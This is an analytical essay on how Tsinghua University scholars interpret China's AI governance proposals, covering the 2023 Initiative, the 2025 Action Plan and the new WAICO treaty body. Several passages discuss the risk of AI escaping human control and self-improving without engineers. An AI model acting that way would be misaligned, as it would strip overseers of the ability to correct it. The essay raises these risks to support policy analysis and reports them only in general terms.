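# Tsinghua University scholars on China's proposals for global AI governance

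## The Chinese proposals and the Tsinghua scholars who comment on them

Since 2023 China has made a series of proposals for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, technical standards and institutions through which countries would steer how people build and use it. President Xi Jinping announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. The longer and more practical Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. A year later China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

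A group of scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing regularly explain and defend these proposals to Chinese and foreign audiences. Three of them, Xue Lan, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian, lead the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). They know the subject well and have close ties to the government whose proposals they discuss.

### The Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme held on 17 and 18 October 2023. China's ambassador to the United Nations (UN), Zhang Jun, submitted the text to the General Assembly in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The Initiative consists of three introductory paragraphs and eleven recommendations, and is not binding on anyone, including China.

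The official English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) starts from the position that countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security". China had already used this formula at home. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces it to the final version of China's generative AI rules of July 2023, which was less restrictive than the draft. The paper uses "safety/security" for the second half of the formula because the Chinese word *anquan* means both, so the formula covers accidents and loss of control as well as attacks and threats to the state.

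On sovereignty, China asks suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries they supply. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and "social systems", a term that covers a country's form of government. On equality, China holds that all countries should have the same right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It supports sharing AI technology under open-source terms, which let anyone use and alter the software. Without naming any country, it objects to "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries or disrupt the supply chain.

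China also proposes a system for testing AI according to its level of risk and treating it differently by tier and category. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The proposal does not specify how many levels of risk there would be, who would run the tests or what would happen to a system that failed them. Other recommendations cover personal data, discrimination, ethics reviews, misuse by terrorists and criminals, and military AI, which China asks major powers in particular to approach prudently.

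In the last recommendation, China calls for developing countries to have a greater voice in AI governance and to receive help in closing the gap with richer ones. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" to establish a new international body, which commits it to talks but not to a particular design. Elsewhere in the text, China favours decisions by consensus, with full respect for differences in national policy. Such a rule reassures small states, but it would also let one reluctant government delay a common standard.

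### The Action Plan of 2025

The organisers of the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai, published the Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The full text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), opens by calling AI an "international public good". Economists use "public good" only for things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Chinese documents use it more loosely, for something whose benefits should be open to all countries. AI does not fit the economists' definition well, because a company can refuse access to its models and the chips that run them are scarce. The phrase is best read as a claim about how states should treat AI.

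Under the six principles that follow, countries should develop AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect national sovereignty, keep AI in line with development goals, ensure that it is safe and controllable, uphold fairness and inclusiveness, and cooperate openly. The original does not group its 13 numbered actions, but they cover four subjects.

| Subject | Actions | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
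| Developing and using AI | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Spread AI through industry, farming, health care and education; have public services lead in adopting it; remove barriers to technology |
| What AI needs to run | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Build computing power, data centres and clean energy; support open-source communities; share data lawfully; set standards for energy and water use |
| Standards and safety | 8, 10 | Develop technical standards with international bodies; assess risks, manage AI by category and tier, and share information about threats |
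| International cooperation | 11, 12, 13 | Use the UN as the main channel; help developing countries; bring companies and research institutes into the discussion |

Two terms in the plan recur throughout the debate. The "Global South" loosely refers to the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. "Capacity-building" means helping a country use, develop and regulate AI itself, for example with training, computing power, data and institutions. Action 12, which covers this in the most detail, encourages the leading AI countries to build infrastructure with developing ones, set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, assemble datasets together and create platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments.

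The plan leans towards development. Eight of the 13 actions concern building, supplying or spreading AI, and only action 10 is mainly about safety, although the actions on open-source software, standards and public services also include safety requirements. The language on trade is milder than in 2023, with a general wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers" replacing the objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures. The plan no longer covers military AI or explicitly demands human control, though "controllability" is still among its principles.

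The plan is more specific about the UN than the Initiative is. China now backs two named mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The plan does not mention WAICO, even though China proposed it at the same conference. Although it is called a plan, it has no budget, timetable or list of who should carry out each action.

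### I-AIIG, CISS and the three scholars

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a research institute under the university as a whole rather than one department. One of its stated aims is "to provide intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Xue is its dean, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, chairs its academic committee. Its vice deans include Xiao and Liang, who is a professor at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management.

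The institute's forum during WAIC in July 2026 drew more than 300 people and had support from several UN agencies. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), Xue chaired the high-level dialogue and Liang chaired a roundtable on what China can contribute to global AI governance. Xiao moderated the opening session and a discussion of international organisations.

Xiao is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which readers easily confuse with I-AIIG. CISS dates from November 2018. Its founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and its director is Da Wei, a professor of international relations. It studies security and relations between the major powers, with AI as one topic among several, whereas I-AIIG works only on AI governance. CISS states that it "serves China's foreign policy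 and national security endeavors", a plainer statement of loyalty than I-AIIG's. It runs mainly on donations, according to its *Support Us* page, but a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee heads its management committee. CISS also lists Xue among its personnel.

Xue has closer ties to the state than the other two scholars. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and moved to Tsinghua in 1996. He is also dean of Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme mainly for students from abroad. Outside the university, he has held three official posts that writers often mention, though the evidence that he still holds them is stronger for some than for others.

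Xue Lan's most relevant post is chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that he "was" its chair, as though he had stepped down. But two later biographies list the post as current. They are Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (July 2026) and *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, published the same summer by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy.

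He has also been a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory position with China's cabinet. The United Nations' *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025) lists the title in July 2025, as does Schwarzman College's undated profile *Lan Xue*. The two biographies from the summer of 2026 omit it. Short biographies leave things out, so he may still hold the post, but this is less certain than that he holds the chair.

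Xue Lan's seat on the UN committee runs until 31 July 2029. It carries limited weight on AI because the committee's 24 members meet once a year to advise the UN's Economic and Social Council on public administration and sustainable development. Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee* notes that he serves in a personal capacity, so he does not speak there for China.

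It is harder to establish how much influence these positions carry. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, and Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council. They add that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. Similar wording in two documents suggests that ideas also pass from advisers to the government. In 2021 the expert committee published ethical norms that called for AI to be kept always under human control, and nearly the same words appeared in the Initiative two years later. Xue may therefore sometimes be interpreting language he helped to circulate, although the idea was common by then and the similarity does not prove that he or his colleagues drafted any of the Initiative.

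Xue's standing abroad does not depend on official documents. He signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists warned of catastrophic risks. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Science* on extreme risks from AI. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) records that in April 2026 he spoke at a public meeting in Washington on the same subject, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders.

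### Where the commentary appears

Much of what the three scholars say about China's proposals reaches the public through state media: the news agency Xinhua, the newspapers *People's Daily*, *China Daily* and *Global Times*, and the international television channel CGTN. Xinhua has the rank of a ministry. *People's Daily* is the official newspaper of the Communist Party, and *Global Times* is a more combative tabloid under its control. State Media Monitor's *China*, a profile from August 2026, found no independent governing board or charter of editorial autonomy at any of the organisations it mapped. The US government took a similar view in 2020. The State Department's *Designation of Additional Chinese Media Entities as Foreign Missions* raised to nine the number of Chinese media organisations whose American operations the US treats as arms of a foreign government. The nine include all five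 of these outlets.

These outlets often publish short opinion pieces or quote a few sentences. Liang wrote for *China Daily* in February 2025 that China offers a more open, fair and effective path for AI governance, an argument that Tsinghua University's *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025) ("Liang Zheng: China is shaping AI governance mechanisms") summarised for Chinese readers. Several of the Chinese proposals have similar names. When Liang praised the "GGI" in CGTN's *Expert* (2025), he meant the Global Governance Initiative, a broader Chinese proposal about the international order. Sixteen Chinese organisations, most of them little known abroad, released another "global AI governance initiative" in 2026, and Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* also quotes Liang on it.

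The scholars can also use I-AIIG's own reports and forums, where they have more room for detail. Xiao writes for foreign readers as well. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), first published in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (2026) argued that the two countries should keep talking about shared risks while they compete. Chinese editors have no control over such an article, though Xiao still works for a Chinese university.

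Open criticism can end a career. In July 2020 police detained Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua law professor and outspoken critic of Xi, for nearly a week. After his release the university dismissed him, his friends told Reuters (2020). According to Ma and Guo, in *Chinese professor known for challenging the party leadership sacked by university*, Tsinghua cited rules that forbid academics to undermine the Party. Xu had attacked Xi directly, so his case does not show that a technical objection to an AI policy would bring the same punishment. But scholars at Tsinghua know of it, and a professor who had serious doubts about one of Xi's own initiatives would have good reason not to publish them.

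Praise from these scholars is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is sound, and they may have noticed flaws they don't mention. Their explanations of how something would work, and the risks they choose to stress, are more informative. Xue's interview with *People's Daily* in July 2026, translated by Pekingnology, contains both kinds of material. The interviewer brought up Xi several times and asked about the Party's philosophy of governance, and Xue praised Xi's "vision and foresight". He also ranked loss of control as the most worrying of three kinds of AI risk, and said the world must avoid reaching a stage where AI improves itself without human engineers.

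## How the scholars read the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

The Tsinghua scholars treat the two documents as stages of a single policy, in which the Initiative set out the principles and the Action Plan began to put them into practice. They read both mainly as documents about development. Xue is a partial exception, because he has warned publicly that people could lose control of AI.

### The Initiative as a foundation

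Researchers at CISS commented on the Initiative within a few months of its announcement. Zhu Rongsheng told Xinhua in November 2023 that the lack of international consensus was one of the hardest problems in AI governance, and that China had given other countries something useful to discuss. According to Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023), Zhu also believed that the Initiative ensures equal rights and opportunities for all countries. That is too strong, because a non-binding call for equal treatment cannot guarantee it.

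Sun and He (2024), in *Plugging the intelligence gap*, paid more attention to the obstacles. Sun Chenghao works at CISS and He Sijing at a research association in Shanghai. They worried that American efforts to hold back China's technology would split AI governance into blocs, and that governments and companies would fight over who writes the rules. They conceded that some countries of the Global South would be hard to bring into a single framework, partly because those countries had little experience of regulating AI. They recommended the Initiative's own method of wide participation, consensus and gradual progress, but did not explain how it would overcome the disagreements they described.

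Public comments that Xue made on the Initiative in 2023 and 2024 are hard to find. A bibliography from his institute lists three articles from those years that he wrote or co-wrote on international rules for AI and other new technologies, but none has the Initiative in its title.

That bibliography belongs to a draft paper on global AI governance and the "Chinese approach", which Tsinghua University's I-AIIG produced with the technology company Alibaba and released for consultation. Two Alibaba staff and two I-AIIG researchers wrote it, and Xiao and Liang reviewed it. The draft is undated but must have been written between July and September 2024, because a UN resolution of that July had passed and a UN report due that September had not appeared.

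The four writers describe the Initiative in largely official language, as a concrete step in carrying out three broader Chinese initiatives on development, security and civilisation, and as a sign that China is a responsible power. Their proposals for building on it are more original. They propose a UN committee on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. They also want countries to share platforms for computing, data, testing and information about risks, and to discuss recognising one another's assessment results. Several of these ideas reappear in the Action Plan a year later, though they were common enough that the government could have found them elsewhere.

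Alibaba's influence on the draft is easy to see. A boxed section promotes the company's language models, and the recommendations are that governments rely mainly on the market for computing power and data and avoid regulating too early. Xiao's (2024) newspaper article, *AI全球治理,应追求“两翼齐飞”* ("Global AI governance should fly on both wings"), contains some of the same sentences, including a call for fair and non-discriminatory market access. Alibaba has an obvious interest in such access because it sells cloud computing internationally.

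The draft, Xiao's article and Liang's *China Daily* article of February 2025 also share a slogan, which Liang worded as "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". Xiao cited a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 78% of Chinese respondents, 76% of Saudis and 71% of Indians agreed that AI products do more good than harm. People in Germany, Canada and some other rich countries were less positive. Xiao concluded that agreement on AI safety was still a long way off, and that safety was only one part of governance and did not belong solely to a club of developed countries. The survey shows that attitudes to AI differ widely, but Ipsos asked about products and services, so the answers are weak evidence on whether more advanced AI is dangerous.

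Liang's article, which Tsinghua University reprinted in full, is the most openly political of the three. He blames Western countries for forming "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons and presents China's approach, including the Initiative, as an open alternative within the UN. His complaint fits the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies with its own AI process, but not the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Sun and He point out that China signed the summit's declaration, and Liang himself cites the summit as a sign of growing consensus.

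By 2026, scholars were treating the Initiative as background. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, called it the "normative foundation" of China's approach and valued it most for opposing the use of AI governance to contain rivals. Since the Initiative is not binding, "normative" can only mean that it sets out values. Xiao seems to accept this, adding that governance succeeds because countries build institutions, not because they issue declarations.

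### Liang's reading of the Action Plan

On the day the Action Plan came out, Tsinghua University's Liang Zheng told *Global Times* that the plan rested on three connected points: development, open cooperation and effective governance. He put development first because AI already affects the economy and society. Open cooperation meant open-source software at home and joint work abroad. The US leads in advanced models and China has many places to apply them, he said, so the best technical solutions need both countries. Effective governance meant balancing innovation against risk, with government, universities, companies and the public each playing a part.

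This is a fair summary of the plan's priorities, since many of the 13 actions concern building and spreading AI. It leaves out the role of the UN and national sovereignty, which is one of the six principles.

Liang added that governance as China understands it "is not regulation" but a way of promoting development and ensuring security. Yet he praised China's rules on generative AI and on labelling AI-generated content, which place legal duties on companies. According to the I-AIIG and Alibaba draft, developers in China file their models with the authorities, and the requirements include a set of at least 4,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 95%. The Action Plan proposes no comparable requirements between countries.

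Liang argued that the many governments calling for "people-centred" AI mean different things by it. In his account, Western countries mean protecting each person's privacy and rights, while China means putting "the people" at the centre, which he explained as seeking the greatest benefit for society and balancing individual against collective interests. In Chinese, *ren* is a person or human being, while *renmin* is the people as a whole. The English version of the Action Plan loses this distinction. The first principle in the official Chinese text is AI for good and "for the people" (*wei min*), but the English version translates the second phrase as "in service of humanity".

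The contrast is overdrawn. The plan never mentions human rights, but it calls several times for protecting privacy or personal data. Western laws also weigh individual rights against the public interest, and in 2024 Sun and He described the Chinese view as both protecting individual rights and improving common wellbeing. More importantly, Liang's version would allow a government to trade one person's privacy for a benefit to society, but he doesn't say who would judge when the trade is worth making. Governments could all endorse people-centred AI and still disagree about facial recognition in public squares.

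### The contrast with the American plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* three days before China's Action Plan. Liang (2025) compared the two in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for Xinhua. He cited American proposals to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", to counter certain countries' influence in international bodies, and to tighten export controls and encourage allies to follow. He wrote that China, by contrast, had designed each of its 13 actions as a coordinated global effort.

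To support this, Liang wrote that "global" appears 20 times in the Action Plan and "international" 16 times, while "cooperation" and "exchange" together appear 21 times. These counts are correct for the Chinese text, including its title. (The English translation has "global" 19 times.) But the counts prove little. Eight of the 20 uses of "global" are in names, such as the Global South, the Global Digital Compact and the plan's own title. So are four of the 16 uses of "international", as in the International Telecommunication Union. Liang also gave no count for the American plan, so readers can't tell whether his numbers are high.

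Such counts can show a document's topics but not what it requires anyone to do. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version uses "we need to" more than 20 times and never uses "must" or "shall".

The quotations are better evidence than the numbers, because they show a government openly trying to keep technology from its rivals. But the White House was setting policy for its own agencies, while China was addressing the world. It would be fairer to compare the American plan with China's domestic strategy, which also uses the language of competition. The I-AIIG and Alibaba draft quotes China's national AI plan of 2017, which called AI a "new focus of international competition".

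The American National Standards Institute also saw competition in the Action Plan. Its notice, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), describes the plan as a reflection of China's ambition to shape AI governance while technological rivalry intensifies. That is compatible with much of what Liang says, since a country can sincerely want common standards and also expect to gain from helping to write them.

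### Weak enforcement and a non-binding plan

Xue presented an I-AIIG report called *From Consensus to Action* in Shanghai on 27 July 2025, the day after the Action Plan came out. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), the institute found that the world was moving from theory to action, but that consensus was fragile, enforcement weak and execution uneven. It recommended human-centred values in AI, "agile" rules that governments can revise quickly, areas of safe cooperation between the major powers, and more inclusive international networks.

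Liang repeated the assessment in his Xinhua column three weeks later, calling the existing consensus "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation". He described the Action Plan as a significant step forward that would turn "shared values into shared actions".

The plan answers the diagnosis only in part. Liang credits China with releasing it jointly with "international partners", but the text names none and nobody signed it. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025) ("Letter dated 30 July 2025 to the Secretary-General") records that China sent the plan to the Secretary-General four days after its release. That brought it to the attention of every member state without committing any of them. The plan is as weak on enforcement as the agreements Liang criticises, because a government that ignores it breaks no promise and faces no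 review.

The plan has more substance where it supports outside institutions. China called for an early start to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. But Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), an overview of the year, describes their work as largely advisory and dependent on voluntary cooperation.

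In the same overview, I-AIIG criticizes non-binding statements in general, saying that a "flood" of them creates "an illusion of action". It lists the Action Plan among the year's governance measures without singling it out for this criticism or exempting it. The institute also complains that governance lacks a common "yardstick" for turning broad agreement into measurable standards. The Action Plan doesn't provide one, so it falls short by the institute's own test.

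A defender of the plan could reply that international agreements often begin as voluntary statements, and that China and its partners founded WAICO within a year. On this view, the plan is a step towards stronger commitments, a more modest claim than Liang's. Xue still saw the problem as unsolved in July 2026. According to I-AIIG, he argued at that month's forum in Shanghai that the main challenge had shifted from whether to govern AI to how to govern it in a practical and coordinated way.

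### Development and the risk of losing control

In his *People's Daily* interview, translated in Pekingnology as *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), Xue sorts the risks of AI into three categories: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, meaning AI's impact on different parts of society. He thinks that misuse and loss of control have already begun to emerge, but that systemic effects are only starting to appear because AI has not yet spread through society on a large scale.

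The Action Plan includes measures against misuse and addresses some wider effects, such as bias and energy use, but not effects on jobs. It contains little on loss of control, the risk that worries Xue most, beyond a general principle of controllability and a reference to emergency response.

Xue himself is much more definite. He told *People's Daily* that humanity must retain "ultimate control" over AI and must never delegate value judgements to it. He noted that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he did not answer directly, but warned that self-improving AI was dangerous because nobody could know how capable it would become.

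Xue had discussed the same dangers with an American audience in April 2026, when he joined Senator Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill online from China (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). The other speakers were Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. All four agreed that prominent warnings were not overstated, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity.

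In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng also indicated that Xue had joined him and Tegmark in a statement against building superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at every job. If Zeng is right, Xue has gone well beyond the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan, neither of which proposes to halt any line of research.

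When Sanders asked whether countries had come together to address the threat, Xue replied that their efforts were "not enough and not very effective". He explained that the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI powers to design safeguards together. He mentioned the AI summits and the UN's new bodies, but named neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan in the answers I-AIIG published. He may have been adapting his answers to an American audience, but the two proposals had evidently not changed his opinion that international efforts were falling short.

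Xue was more positive about regulation inside China, though he admitted that it still had "weaknesses and problems". He said Chinese regulators act quickly, accept that their rules may have holes and fix them later. He added that they try to work with companies and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may be enough, except when there is clear danger to the public interest. This is a sensible way to handle most harms, because a government can correct a poor labelling rule a year later, but it might not get a second chance after a loss of control over AI. Xue's exception for clear dangers would help only if regulators recognised the danger in time, and he had just told Sanders how uncertain the risks are.

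Xue also rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the US and China are in an AI race. He argued that disruptive inventions could put companies from other countries in the lead, so the real contest is a global one to build models that are both good and safe. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), he proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers would develop safety technology, recognise common standards and monitor risks together. This idea is useful whether or not there is a race, but his argument that there isn't one is less convincing, since three months later he told *People's Daily* that perhaps only China and the US had the resources to develop large models.

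The invitation drew criticism in the US. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* stressed Xue's role on a government-backed committee. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the US set the global standard. But Xue's official ties are a poor reason to dismiss his warnings about extreme risks. Tegmark and Krueger share those warnings, which go further than China's own plan.

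One can believe both that poorer countries need more AI and that the most advanced AI is dangerous. Xue comes close to saying this in the *People's Daily* interview, where he argues that countries unable to build large models can still find new uses for them. By that reasoning, governments could spread existing systems widely while strictly limiting the few companies building the most advanced ones.

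The Action Plan does not draw this line. It encourages "bold experimentation" and "innovation breakthroughs" without special limits on the most capable systems. Its support for open-source software makes the line harder to enforce, because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Tsinghua I-AIIG found in its overview that open models had helped small companies but also significantly increased the risk of misuse.

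Xue and his colleagues differ more on when governments should act. The I-AIIG and Alibaba draft accepts that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, but it concludes that only development can solve the risks that development creates, and warns against regulating possible dangers as if they already existed. Xue told *People's Daily* that "advance preparation is essential" because experience with older technologies will not solve the new problems.

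## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

WAICO is the first of China's proposals for AI governance to take the form of a treaty. Its members take on obligations, such as an annual payment towards its budget. WAICO is outside the UN, although China has said repeatedly that the UN should lead on AI governance. Xue argues that the two do not conflict.

### From proposal to treaty

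Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO when he opened WAIC on 26 July 2025. Chinese officials said from the start that it would not displace existing institutions. They called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 the government was speeding up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

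Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and a senior official from the Russian president's office among the signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended but was not a party. Eight more countries signed later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

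These later signatures explain why accounts of the membership differ. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, gives the fullest list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list has 37 countries: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members.

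The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, Japan or any member of the European Union. India is also missing, which is a larger gap because China presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's land and people. China alone accounts for more than a third of that population.

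The signed agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of preparing the organisation and bringing it into operation.

### What the agreement sets up

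Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer and professor at the University of the Aegean in Greece, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to widen cooperation on fair and non-discriminatory terms, to narrow the divide in access to AI, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI.

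Article 3 also sets out what WAICO would do day to day. It would run a platform that matches countries in need of AI with suppliers, and help members with capacity-building, scientific research and open-source software. It would also align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, and promote "convergence" with the UN's work. None of these functions involves inspecting AI developers or limiting the most advanced systems. The Council, WAICO's governing body, could set up a subsidiary body on safety, but the agreement does not require one.

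Every member state has a seat on the Council, and a Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", though the agreement does not define the chair's powers. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

Under Article 7, the Council can take decisions only if two-thirds of the members attend, and they must first try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The table applies these rules to three sizes of membership, assuming nobody abstains.

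| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the minimum for the agreement to take effect) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 (the signatories of 16 July) | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 (founding members in November) | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but it would be 14, because two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13. He also warns that a single vote could carry a decision in a WAICO of three states, though this could happen only if the other member present abstained. His broader worry is sound, because until others ratify, two governments could run an organisation that claims to speak for the world.

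This voting rule gives China no veto. With all 38 members present, China would need 12 other members to join it in blocking a proposal. Under the consensus that the Initiative favoured, one reluctant government could prevent a decision, but under this rule it could only delay one.

China may have more influence through money and expertise than through its vote. The Council will set members' annual contributions using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may consider their ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's aims. Even so, a company that sells AI could help fund a body that matches buyers with sellers and aligns the standards they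 use. Much will depend on financial rules that the Council has yet to write.

Members can leave with at least a year's notice, but they still owe any unpaid contributions. Magliveras expects some members to consider leaving if few other countries ratify.

### Xue's argument that WAICO complements the UN

Xue discussed WAICO in his July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology translated. When the interviewer asked why the UN still mattered, he said some people wondered whether WAICO was meant to replace it in certain areas. He called this "a complete misconception".

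Xue said the UN's 193 member states give it legitimacy and the power to bring governments together, and that a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. But he said many issues still have to be turned into concrete action. He argued that WAICO would do this and "therefore complements" the UN's work. He hoped more countries would join WAICO.

The conclusion repeats what Chinese officials had said a year earlier, so Xue's own contribution is the reasoning. He is right that no rival can match the UN's breadth. WAICO's 38 founding members equal about a fifth of the UN's membership. He probably overstates the force of moral condemnation. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, which governments often ignore with little consequence. I-AIIG itself has described the work of the UN's new AI bodies as largely advisory.

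Resolutions also need bodies to carry them out, but the UN already has agencies for practical work, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). As Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the ITU has universal membership and a mandate centred on closing the digital divide. Xue would need to explain why China and its partners could not have given it more money and a larger role in AI. There may be good reasons, such as speed or a wish to avoid disputes between the major powers, but he gave none in the interview.

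The last step is the weakest. WAICO would plainly complement the UN if it only carried out UN decisions, and part of its job is close to that. According to SESEC, one of WAICO's three priorities is to support the UN, including by implementing the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals. But WAICO is also supposed to align its members' rules and standards and build policy consensus among them, which is the UN's role in Xue's division of labour.

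WAICO might therefore shape UN decisions as well as carry them out. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO produced binding rules on AI, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Global Dialogue, and any UN treaty would have to build on its work. It is uncertain whether WAICO will produce such rules, but even a non-binding joint position from a group of 38 states would have influence in Geneva.

The Initiative had supported talks on a new AI body "within the United Nations framework", but the agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Talks within the UN need not end in a UN body, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, also works on AI from outside the UN. But China criticises small groups of countries for making rules outside the UN, so it now has to show that WAICO is different.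 Its best evidence is that any state may apply to join.

Guterres gave China some support. In Shanghai he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His presence makes it hard to argue that the UN's leadership sees WAICO as hostile. But the "natural development" remark links one Chinese proposal to another and does not settle how WAICO and the UN should divide their work. A secretary-general also cannot commit the UN's member states to a view of the new organisation.

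I-AIIG has its own interest in good relations between WAICO and the UN. It works with the UN as well as commenting on it, so a serious rivalry between the two organizations would put the institute in an awkward position. Xue contributed remarks to a consultation in March 2026, and the institute took part in a side event in Geneva in July, the month the Global Dialogue first met. It is also involved in a hub of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm.

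Researchers at CISS, the other Tsinghua centre, stress representation more than action. Their *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) presents WAICO as a way to give Global South countries more say in AI governance. This is a good argument for WAICO over the Group of Seven or the OECD, where most of those countries have no seat. It is a weaker argument for supplementing the UN, since every member already has an equal vote in the General Assembly.

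### A second pole in AI governance

Guey and colleagues reached a less comfortable conclusion in a June 2026 preprint, a month before the signing. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua, three in industrial engineering and one in social sciences, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. None lists an affiliation with I-AIIG. They see WAICO as the first organisation designed to anchor a "second pole" in AI governance, built around sovereignty and development, whereas the existing Western-led bodies emphasise rights and safety.

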